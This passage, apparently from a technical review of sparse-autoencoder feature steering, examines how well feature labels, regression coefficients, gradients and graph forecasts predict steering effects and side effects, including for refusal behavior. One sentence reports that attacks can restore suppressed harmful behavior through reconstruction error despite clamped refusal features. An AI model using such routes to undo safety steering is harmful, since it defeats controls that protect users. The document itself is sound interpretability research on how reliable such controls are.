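Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they compare their filtered features with the original result. Relative to their own run on all features, filtering improved the rating by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering is useful for discarding poor features, but it doesn't find better ones to replace them. Because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. Prompting still scored about twice as high, even though its rating covers every concept and the filtered rating covers only those for which the SAE has a promising feature.

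### The same feature in many contexts

The output score comes from one short prompt, so it cannot show whether a feature has the same effect in other contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active.

In each context, they ran the later layers of Gemma-2-2B twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the feature. The difference between the two sets of next-token scores is the effect of removing the feature, a vector with one number per vocabulary token. Because both runs use the reconstruction, the SAE's error does not distort the comparison.

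The researchers then scaled every effect vector to length one and compared the directions. They mainly measured consistency by the average cosine between all pairs of vectors from different contexts. This average is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the next-token scores in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. If half the effects point one way and half the opposite way, the average is slightly below 0, which is hard to distinguish from unrelated directions, so they used further tests to detect such patterns.

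Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of dᵢ, so the edit always has the same direction at the SAE's layer. Any differences in direction between the effect vectors must therefore come from the later layers, which combine the edit with the rest of the context.

Hoang and colleagues tested two groups of features with three types of SAE. One group helped the model recall which country a city is in. The other was active across tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, applying an invented rule or continuing a list of translations. The table shows how many features had effects along one consistent direction and how many had effects that varied within a small set of directions.

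| Features | Tested | One consistent direction | A few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Countries, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Countries, Top-k SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Countries, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Consistent features were rare in every group. For the prompt-dependent tasks, this is because a feature that helps with copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such features can still greatly affect accuracy. In a task that required finding a label in the prompt, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features reduced it to an average of 93.6%. A feature label such as "copies earlier words" could be accurate and still not tell an engineer which words steering would promote.

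These results show that steering successfully with a feature in one context is poor evidence of what it will do in the next. They do not show that only a handful of features can steer. The experiment removed features at their natural strength, whereas most steering adds much more than that, and a large addition might overpower the differences between contexts. Different next-token effects can also amount to the same behavior, as when a refusal begins with "Sorry" in one answer and "I cannot" in another. Hoang and colleagues also tested only one layer of one small model.

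### The same feature at many strengths

A label can also hold at one steering strength and fail at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen proposed testing features on a steering grid, with what to steer on one side (a single feature, several features together or a random direction) and the steering strengths on the other. The usual way of checking a label covers only one cell of this grid.

One experiment in Qwen3-1.7B varied the steering strength of a feature whose top-activating passages contained disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should have kept the disclaimers or added more. The table compares this feature with one labeled "humans creating art", which behaved more simply.

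| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: answers with philosophical terms | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At a strength of 500, the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation. But only 12 of 96 answers at that strength had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-token phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so the change of voice partly coincided with a breakdown in the model's output.

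A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Turning it down to −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label. But it also raised the share in which the model spoke as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, an effect the label gives no reason to expect. The text stayed about as varied as it was without steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the top 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the steering strengths where its style changed. The evidence for a complete change of voice therefore comes mostly from the Gemma feature.

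Labels for single features also failed to describe the effect of steering three together. Turning any one of three Qwen features down to −500 left recipes and instructions intact, but turning down all three sometimes produced a recipe with its headings in place and meaningless codes instead of ingredients. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with none of 360 for five other sets of three features and 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the residual stream by a similar amount. The effect therefore depended on these particular features, although it was uncommon even for them.

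The grids also showed that common checks for broken text, which look for very short outputs and repeated words or characters, can miss degraded outputs. When the researchers turned the same three features up to 500, the outputs' vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal, but such a check flagged none of them, so a developer relying on it would have recorded the run as successful.

### Regression coefficients and steering effects

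Engineers can also choose features statistically, by finding those whose activity is associated with a behavior across many prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests whether these associations predict the effects of steering, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two numbers.

The study uses a regression coefficient to measure the association. For each prompt, let s = d · x be the reading along a feature's decoder direction at the last token, and let y be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The coefficient is the slope of the best-fitting line through these points:

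β = cov(s, y) / var(s)

If β is 0.5, prompts with a reading one unit higher have a log-probability that is 0.5 higher on average. It's tempting to conclude that adding one unit of d would raise the log-probability by 0.5. To check, the researchers added and subtracted a small amount ε along d and measured the slope that steering actually produced:

T = [y(x + εd) − y(x − εd)] / 2ε

They did this for the ten features with the largest coefficients in each task, using new prompts and comparing only prompts with the same answer and length. If the association were causal, β and T would be about equal.

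| Model | Feature–task pairs | Typical size of β relative to T | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90 | About 130 times | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | About 270 times | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | About 400 times | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | About 300 times | 40% |

The difference in size between the coefficient β and the causal effect T is stronger evidence of a real mismatch than the difference in sign. In 20,000 simulations where β and T were truly equal and only sampling noise separated them, about 48% of pairs had opposite signs, but the size gap was never as large as the one observed. Among the 80 pairs where both β and T were clearly different from zero, 22 had opposite signs. The size gap also depends on how the features are chosen. For features picked by a more elaborate measure of importance, β was typically about 22 to 36 times T.

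β can be large even when steering does nothing. Suppose features A and B always have the same activation, and the answer depends only on B. Across prompts, the answer rises with A just as it does with B, so the coefficient for A is 1. But adding to A alone leaves B unchanged, so the answer stays the same. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal this, because none of them contains A without B. The study proves more generally that, without strong assumptions, no statistic computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can determine the effect of an edit that moves activations in a direction those prompts never cover.

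Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the importance measure ranked first for this kind of question raised the probability to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the point, so it does not show how often rankings fail this way.

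### Predicting the effect from gradients

The same study found a much better predictor, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the residual stream. It measures how much a tiny change in each activation would change the log-probability, and its component along d predicts the effect of steering the feature. One backward pass per prompt is enough to predict the effects of all features in a layer. For small steps, the predicted effect had the right sign in all 380 pairs and was almost exactly the right size.

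Those steps were very small, typically changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the researchers added five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half the predicted effect in 39% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model and how they chose the features. Many published demonstrations clamp features to between five and ten times their maximum. Gradients can therefore narrow down the candidates for strong steering, but choosing among them requires testing them at the intended strength.

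Gradients were also useful for choosing groups of features. The researchers chose up to ten features per task with each of several methods, then removed them on new prompts. Removing the groups chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than removing those chosen by correlation or regression coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. A larger effect is not necessarily better, because a feature that strongly affects the target may also strongly affect everything else.

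### What labels are good for

Labels are most reliable as descriptions of when a feature is active, because that is what they are derived from. A developer can use an accurately labeled feature to monitor a conversation or to decide when to switch steering on, even if steering with it does nothing useful. The "primary" feature, for example, would work well as a trigger but poorly as a way to control the model's output. To check such a trigger, the developer has to count missed cases and false alarms on new text, including text where the feature is only weakly active.

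Labels can also supply candidates for steering, though some will backfire, as Anthropic's gender bias awareness feature did. But searching only by label misses features like the "hair" feature, so an engineer should also search by effect on the output. For topics with a distinctive vocabulary, the output score is enough for a first pass. For refusals, an engineer could use the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, averaged over several wordings.

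After that, researchers have to steer the model to learn whether the feature moves the behavior in the intended direction, at which strengths, in which kinds of prompt and in combination with any other steered features. Steering reveals only the effects that someone measures, so researchers should also consider side effects when they choose the feature. O'Brien and colleagues did not do this in their search for a refusal feature.

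## How a change to one feature spreads, and how far it can be forecast

Steering one feature can change others by four routes: overlap between features at the steered layer, responses in later layers, text that the model writes while steered, and compensation, where other parts of the network offset the change. Side effects that pass from feature to feature along these routes form a cascade. A simple formula approximates how much a small push changes a feature in a later layer. In 2026, Duan tested forecasts of individual features' side effects, and *Look Before You Steer* tested forecasts of how strongly a feature must be steered to have its intended effect.

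### Overlap at the steered layer

An SAE feature j computes an input, wⱼ · x + bⱼ, and becomes active when this input exceeds a threshold, which is zero for a ReLU. Adding ad to the residual stream changes the input by exactly

a (wⱼ · d)

The product wⱼ · d measures the overlap between the steered feature's decoder direction, d, and feature j's encoder weights, wⱼ. *Look Before You Steer* approximates it by the cosine between the two features' decoder directions. This works best if wⱼ has a length near one and points the same way as feature j's decoder direction.

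If two features overlap by 0.2, pushing one by 10 raises the other's input by 2. The other feature switches on if its input was 1.5 below the threshold, but if it was 3 below, the feature stays off and the SAE shows no change.

An overlap of 0.2 is realistic. *Look Before You Steer* examined 100 features from an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Their average cosine similarity with their 50 nearest neighbors was 0.194, so a push of 10 along one feature would raise the inputs of its 50 nearest neighbors by about 2 each. In an SAE with about 65,000 features at the same layer, the average was 0.323, because more directions have to fit into the same space. Some of those closer neighbors may be narrower versions of the same concept, and moving those together does little harm.

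Unrelated features also move slightly. The cosine between two random directions in a space of D dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√D, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. A push of 10 then shifts an unrelated feature's input by about 0.16. That shift can switch on only features already close to their thresholds, but an SAE has tens of thousands of features that might be that close.

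With additive steering, the SAE only measures the residual stream, because the model's layers take the stream as input, not the SAE's features. If a neighboring feature activates, the stream has come to resemble the activations that normally accompany that feature's concept. The later layers determine whether this affects the output.

### Responses in later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the direct effect of a change from its total effect. The direct effect is what reaches the output through the residual stream while every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. Only a change at the token producing the output can have a direct effect, because a change at an earlier token has to pass through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

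The logit lens captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, so Arad and colleagues' word lists can miss what the feature does through later layers.

Later layers can cancel or amplify a change made at an earlier layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how one layer responds to small changes in what the previous layer wrote. For certain directions, the response along the same direction is λ times the change, so a change of size s becomes (1 + λ)s after the layer.

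| λ | A change of 1 becomes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | The layer cancels it |
| 0 | 1 | The layer passes it on unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | The layer amplifies it |

The researchers studied pairs of neighboring layers where the second layer partly reversed the first. For the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5. Steering two features equally hard could therefore have very different effects one layer later, although the study did not measure λ for SAE features. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged.

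### Text written under steering

Each word a steered model writes becomes part of the input for every later word, and it stays there after the steering is switched off.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured this route for every feature in a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they generated 896 steered passages of 32 tokens, ran the passages back through the model, and compared the average feature activations with those on unsteered text.

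Steering a feature that is active on "say" raised the activation of a feature for "hello". Steering another feature, active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", made the model write years. Activations rose for features that respond to the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year, while the month feature itself was not among the ten features that increased most. The largest increase, more than three times the next, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. An engineer can therefore have an accurate list of changed features and still not know how the text has changed.

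Chalnev and colleagues then trained a linear map to forecast these changes from the steering direction v alone:

ŷ = vM + b

Here ŷ lists the expected change in each feature, M is a matrix, and b is a term that is the same for every direction. They fitted M and b to the measured effects of 50,000 directions from a larger SAE at the same layer. Because some directions affect the model much more than others, they set each direction's strength so that all of them raised the model's average prediction error on text by the same amount.

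They used the map to design steering vectors that would raise one chosen feature while counteracting the changes common to all steering. They tested the vectors on nine topics and scored the output by multiplying a rating for staying on topic by a rating for coherence, each from 0 to 1. At each method's best strength, the designed vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for vectors built from contrasting prompts and 0.13 for ordinary SAE steering.

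This is indirect evidence that the map captures real effects, since vectors designed with a useless map should not have steered better, but it does not show how accurately the map forecasts any particular side effect. It is also weak evidence about safety behavior, because the topics included weddings and London and the model had no chat training. The designed vectors still caused problems when applied too strongly. At strengths well above the best one, the London vector made the model write only about London's fashion shows and art exhibitions.

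### Compensation

McGrath and colleagues found that a language model can partly repair damage to its computations. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport an athlete played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the score of the token that the undamaged model had ranked first.

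In the examples studied, disabling one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the leading token's score. Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lowered that score, but then lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If the direct effect of disabling a layer is a loss of 10 points, the total loss is only about 3.

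McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers, and they leave open whether other components also compensate when features are disabled. If they do, switching off a harmful feature could leave much of the harmful behavior in place. A small change in the output would also be poor evidence that steering had few internal side effects, because large changes in other components might have kept the output steady.

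Patrawala and colleagues observed a related pattern in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers often partly reversed what the previous layer had added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. Beyond a doubling, the next layer began to lose its ability to correct the change.

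They suggest, but did not test by steering features, that steering may have to exceed the next layer's capacity to correct it before it takes effect. This could explain why Templeton and colleagues needed up to ten times a feature's maximum activation. GPT-2 lacks the pattern, yet bringing its toxicity close to zero in the toxicity trial still took about twice the maximum activation, so correction by the next layer is probably not the only reason steering needs strong settings.

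Behavior can also depend on information that the SAE does not represent. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that attacks can restore suppressed harmful behavior through the reconstruction error, even while a clamp holds refusal features on.

### The first-order formula

Let uⱼ(x) be the activation of feature j in a later layer when the stream at the steered layer is x. Suppose an engineer adds td and raises t gradually from 0 to a. At each point, uⱼ changes at the rate ∇uⱼ · d, its gradient along the steered direction. Adding up these rates over the whole push gives the exact change, as long as uⱼ does not jump:

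Δuⱼ = ∫₀ᵃ ∇uⱼ(x + td) · d dt

If the rate hardly varies during the push, its starting value is a good substitute for all the others. The integral then becomes a simple product, the first-order formula:

Δuⱼ ≈ a ∇uⱼ(x) · d

The change in a later feature is about the steering strength times that feature's gradient along the steered direction. If the gradient is 0.3 and the steering strength is 2, the later feature rises by about 0.6. As Duan points out, a steered feature should have many side effects if its direction aligns with the gradients of many later features. The gradients depend on the model's activations, so the same steering strength can have different side effects in different prompts.

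The overlap example shows where the formula fails. At the steered layer, the gradient of a ReLU feature is wⱼ if the feature is active and zero otherwise. The table compares the change the formula predicts with the actual change for an overlap of 0.2.

| Input before steering | Push of 10: formula | Push of 10: actual | Push of 20: formula | Push of 20: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above threshold | +2 | +2 | +4 | +4 |
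| 1.5 below threshold | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 3 below threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The formula is exact for the active feature but misses every feature that steering switches on. This gap is serious because nearly all of an SAE's features are inactive on any given token. Doubling the push also more than doubles the side effects here, raising the change in the second feature from 0.5 to 2.5 and switching on the third.

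Some SAEs make side effects harder to forecast. The Gemma SAEs in Duan's study use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a positive threshold and the full input above it. A feature with a threshold of 3 jumps from 0 to 3 when its input crosses the threshold, and this jump can't be predicted from gradients measured below the threshold.

Forecasting a feature's input instead of its activation solves the problem at the steered layer, where the input changes by exactly a(wⱼ · d). In later layers, the input doesn't change in proportion to the push when the push is large. One cause is normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard length before a layer computes with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average stream length of about 35 in Llama. A push of 10 at a right angle to a stream of length 35 raises the length to √(35² + 10²) ≈ 36.4, so rescaling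 shrinks everything else in the stream by about 4%. A push of 35 shrinks everything else by 29%, including features that don't overlap with the steered one.

Attention is also limited because it divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens, so once a push directs nearly all of that total to one token, a stronger push cannot direct much more there. These effects help explain why gradients predicted the results of tiny pushes almost perfectly but often failed at five times a feature's maximum activation.

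An engineer can learn the side effects of one feature on one prompt by steering the feature and observing the output, which takes a single extra forward pass. Forecasts become useful when there are thousands of candidate features and many prompts. They need to be based on statistics that take little compute and do not require steering each feature.

### Forecasting stability and collateral spread

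Duan tested such statistics on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, he sampled 300 SAE features, leaving out those almost never or almost always active. He added one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was very active, some where it was weak or inactive, and some chosen at random. He then measured the change in the next-token scores and in the features of a second SAE one to four layers later.

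Stability measures whether a feature has the same effect in different passages. If δᵢ is the change in next-token scores in passage i, and δ̄ is the average change, then

Stability = average of |cos(δᵢ, δ̄)|

A score of 1 means steering always shifts the scores along the same line. Because the formula ignores the sign of the cosine, an exactly opposite effect counts as consistent. Duan also computed a signed version that penalizes reversals.

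Collateral spread measures how many other features move:

Collateral spread = C / (E + ε)

C is the average number of later features whose activation changes by more than 0.05, counted over a fixed panel of frequently active features. E is the average length of δᵢ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by E keeps a feature from getting a low score just because it has little effect. If two features each change 12 others, but E is 4 for one and 2 for the other, their scores are 3 and 6.

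The forecasts used four kinds of statistics:

- Geometry includes the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and decoder crowding, which is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbors.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature is active on ordinary text.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features are active at the same time.
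- The direct-logit footprint measures how large and how concentrated a feature's logit-lens scores are.

Duan's main forecast left out activation strength, to show that the other statistics carry information of their own. He fitted a regression on four fifths of the features, forecast the rest, and repeated this until every feature had a forecast. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measurement, which is 1 if the order matches perfectly and 0 if there is no relationship. The comparison forecast uses only how often a feature is active.

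| Model | Signed stability, main forecast | Signed stability, frequency only | Features moved, main forecast | Features moved, frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The statistics help predict side effects, but a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation in rank. In Gemma, they barely predicted the unsigned version of stability, with a correlation of 0.03.

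The statistic that best predicted the number of moved features varied by model. In GPT-2 it was decoder crowding, with a correlation of 0.47, while in Pythia and Llama it was the direct-logit footprint. An engineer therefore has to refit the regression for each new model, which means steering a few hundred of its features before forecasting the effects of steering the remaining thousands.

In a more practical test, Duan ranked features not used to fit the regression by a score that combined high stability with low collateral spread. He chose features from the top of the ranking, which were predicted to be clean, and from the bottom, which were predicted to be messy, and restricted both groups to similar predicted effect sizes. He then steered both groups on new passages and compared the results.

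| Model | Features per group | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32 | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

In GPT-2, features predicted to be clean had less collateral spread and were more stable, though the difference in collateral spread was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, they had 26% less collateral spread but were not significantly more stable. In Gemma, the 4% reduction in collateral spread was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

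Comparing the cleanest features with the messiest makes the forecast look more useful than it is. An engineer without a forecast would choose more or less at random, and Duan also steered randomly chosen features. In GPT-2, the random features had a stability of about 0.58 and a collateral spread of 3.83. The predicted-clean features were significantly better on stability but not on collateral spread. In Gemma, the random group had a collateral spread of 0.434, almost the same as the clean group's 0.433.

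Even the features predicted to be clean had inconsistent effects in Llama. With a cosine of 0.22 between an effect and the average direction, only about 5% of the effect's squared length lies along that direction, so most of the effect depended on the passage.

The result also depended on the SAE. When Duan replaced the Llama SAEs of about 32,000 features with SAEs of about 128,000, the main forecast no longer separated the groups significantly on either measure. A forecast based only on the direct-logit footprint identified features that were more stable, but not features with less collateral spread. A developer who retrains an SAE would need to validate the forecast again.

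The steering in this study was very weak. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities was at most 0.007, while Siu and colleagues discarded settings only when this divergence exceeded 0.1. The study tested other strengths only in GPT-2. Predicted-clean features stayed more stable there at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, but their advantage in collateral spread was no longer significant at 2. Steering in actual use is often far stronger, which pushes many more features across their thresholds.

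The measurements also miss much of a possible cascade. They exclude any spread through generated text and cover only frequently active features, so a feature for something rare, such as instructions for making a weapon, might not be in the panel. Duan did not measure refusals, bias or other safety behavior. A low collateral score is therefore not evidence that a feature is safe to steer.

### Forecasting how hard a feature is to steer

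*Look Before You Steer* measured how strongly a feature must be steered to change refusal, a safety behavior. The study selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those with too little effect on the model's output. It steered each remaining feature at strengths up to 20 on 100 safety prompts and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

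The researchers compared this strength with neighbor density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbors. A negative correlation means that features with closer neighbors needed less steering.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the 10-point rise | Correlation among those features | Correlation among all features |
|---|---|---|---|
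| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | About 0 | +0.275 |

The strongest correlation, −0.546, comes from Gemma-2-9B, where nearly every feature reached the target. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, a similar correlation weakens to −0.222 once the features that never reached the target are included, and these are the features an engineer would most like to rule out in advance. In Qwen, the relationship reversed when all features were included, because those that failed to reach the target tended to have closer neighbors.

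A likely explanation for the Gemma result is that steering a feature also pushes its neighbors, some of which also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected features as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. If so, the benefit depends on which neighbors a feature has as well as how close they are.

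The forecast can rank features but can't predict the steering strength each one needs. A regression on the geometric and co-activation statistics explained almost none of the variation in required strength, partly because the study tried only a few strengths. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 successful features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The refusal measure was also crude. It searched for set phrases and found only 46 of the 80 refusals in a check of 160 answers. The researchers argue that these errors probably hide part of the relationship between the statistics and the required strength, which is plausible if the missed refusals are spread evenly across features.

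A feature that is easy to steer can still have many side effects. Decoder crowding lowered the required steering strength in Gemma, but in Duan's GPT-2 test it was associated with changes in more features. These findings concern different models and behaviors, so they do not prove a trade-off, but they show why a developer should forecast the required strength and the side effects separately. The output scores of Arad and colleagues help identify features that can steer a model, but not what else those features will change.

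Suppose feature A overlaps its neighbors by 0.3 and feature B overlaps its neighbors by 0.1. Raising refusals by 10 points takes a push of 2 on A or a push of 10 on B. If an engineer pushes each feature by 5, A moves its neighbors' inputs by 1.5 and B by 0.5. If the engineer instead pushes each just enough to gain the 10 points, the inputs move by 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. A therefore has larger side effects than B at equal strength, but smaller ones for the same gain in refusals.

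A developer choosing a safeguard needs the second comparison. Duan made the first, but divided by the total change in next-token scores, which partly adjusts for how much each feature does. That total includes both wanted and unwanted changes. *Look Before You Steer* proposes testing each feature at its minimum effective strength and at a common low strength, using unrelated benchmarks for reasoning and truthfulness, but leaves those tests to future work.

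## How an interaction graph is built and what it can predict

Duan's statistics rank features by how many others they are likely to disturb, but a developer also needs to know which features those are. Disturbing even one feature is dangerous if the model's refusals depend on it, whereas disturbing twenty punctuation features may be harmless. An interaction graph could show which features a change would affect. Researchers have built several kinds of graph from features, but mostly to explain what a model did on a given text rather than to predict the effects of steering.

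### Nodes, edges and weights

Each node in an interaction graph is a feature. An edge runs from feature i to feature j if changing i directly changes j, and its weight wᵢⱼ is the change in j per unit of change in i. For example, raising i by 2 raises j by 1 if the weight is 0.5, and lowers j by 0.6 if the weight is −0.3.

Weights depend on the scale of each feature. If one feature usually reaches 5 and another 100, a change of 2 is large for the first and negligible for the second. Dividing each feature's activations by that feature's typical value makes the weights easier to compare.

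A graph for safety work also needs nodes that represent behavior, such as the log-probability of a refusal. Without them, a developer would know which features changed but would still have to guess what the model will do.

Researchers can obtain edges in at least five ways.

| Kind of edge | What it measures | What it costs | Shows direction of effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | How often or how strongly two features are active together | One run of the model over a body of text | No |
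| Conditional dependence | Whether two features still vary together once the other features are taken into account | The same run, plus a regression for each feature | No |
| Decoder similarity | The cosine between two decoder directions | No text, only the SAE's weights | No |
| Gradient-based attribution | The effect of a very small change on a given prompt | One backward pass per target feature and prompt | Yes |
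| Measured intervention | The change after steering at a chosen strength | At least one steered forward pass per feature and prompt | Yes |

Co-activation, conditional dependence and decoder similarity cannot show that one feature affects another, because measuring them does not involve changing a feature or calculating what a change would do. For example, a feature for Paris and a feature for the Eiffel Tower may be active on the same passages only because both respond to the text.

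Testing for conditional dependence removes some of these false edges. An analyst predicts each feature from all the others and keeps an edge only where one feature improves the prediction of another beyond what the remaining features provide. If a feature for France explains why the Paris and Eiffel Tower features occur together, the edge between them disappears, but it stays if the SAE has no feature for the common cause.

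This method can also create false edges. Suppose a travel feature is active exactly when a text mentions a flight or a hotel. If the travel feature is active and the text doesn't mention a flight, it must mention a hotel. The flight and hotel features are therefore negatively related once the analyst accounts for travel, even if neither affects the other.

Decoder similarity shows how much steering one feature also pushes along its neighbors' directions, but not how later layers transform that push. Chalnev and colleagues give an example from a group of wedding features they assembled in an early version of Gemma. They found features for parents and siblings when they searched for similar decoder directions, and features for the bride and groom, the ceremony, the venue and the party when they searched for similar measured effects. They curated the group by hand from one starting feature,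 so the example doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

Gradients and interventions do measure cause, and which one takes less compute depends on the edges needed. One steered forward pass shows how a feature affects all later features, so filling in the roughly 268 million possible edges for an SAE with 16,384 features takes 16,384 steered passes per prompt. One backward pass from a target feature gives the edges from every earlier feature. A developer who wants to protect 20 safeguard features therefore needs only 20 backward passes per prompt, however many features are candidates for steering.

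Measuring effects on generated text takes far more compute. Chalnev and colleagues needed about 470 million tokens to do this for one layer of a small model.

### Adding up the paths

Suppose feature A affects B with a weight of 0.5 and C with a weight of −0.3. B affects a later feature D with a weight of 0.8, and C affects D with a weight of 0.4. An engineer raises A by 10.

- Along the path through B, D changes by 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +4.
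- Along the path through C, D changes by 10 × (−0.3) × 0.4 = −1.2.

The forecast for D is the sum, +2.8. A and D share no edge, so a developer who looked only at A's direct neighbors would miss this side effect.

For a larger graph, let W be the matrix with wᵢⱼ in row i and column j, and let p be a row of numbers with the push on each feature. The changes after one step are pW, after two steps pW², and so on. The total is

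Δ = p + pW + pW² + … = p(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In a graph without cycles the sum ends, because no path visits a node twice. Features in successive layers form such a graph, since a layer cannot affect an earlier layer within one forward pass on one token. In the example, p = (10, 0, 0, 0) and the result is (10, 5, −3, 2.8).

Generated text can create cycles in the graph, because a feature may make a word more likely and that word may then raise the feature again on later tokens. If each round adds half as much as the previous one, the total change is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times the original change. If each round adds more than the previous one, the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

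The weights must also be direct effects. An engineer who steers A and records the change in D will measure 0.28 per unit, which already includes the paths through B and C. Adding an edge of 0.28 from A to D would count those paths twice and double the forecast to 5.6. If T is the matrix of total effects, with ones on the diagonal, the direct weights are W = I − T⁻¹. This formula holds only if effects are linear and the graph includes every relevant feature.

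Thresholds cause a different kind of error. If C's activation was 1 before steering, it can fall only by 1, to zero. The path through C then lowers D by 0.4 instead of 1.2, and D rises by 3.6.

| Push on A | Matrix forecast for D | Change in D if C stops at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

The forecast is exact until the push reaches about 3.3, where C falls to zero. After that, C can no longer offset any further rise in D, so a graph fitted to gentle steering would underestimate the side effects of strong steering. It could even get the sign wrong. If C affected D with a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.4, the matrix would forecast a fall of 0.5, but D would actually rise by 2.5.

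A program can handle such cases by working through the features in layer order and applying each feature's threshold before passing the change on. It then needs the distance of every feature, including inactive features, from its threshold on the given prompt.

The matrix formula is also limited because it always predicts that steering a feature in opposite directions will have opposite effects. It therefore could not have predicted the result for the disclaimer feature in Qwen, where steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer.

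### Feature flow graphs

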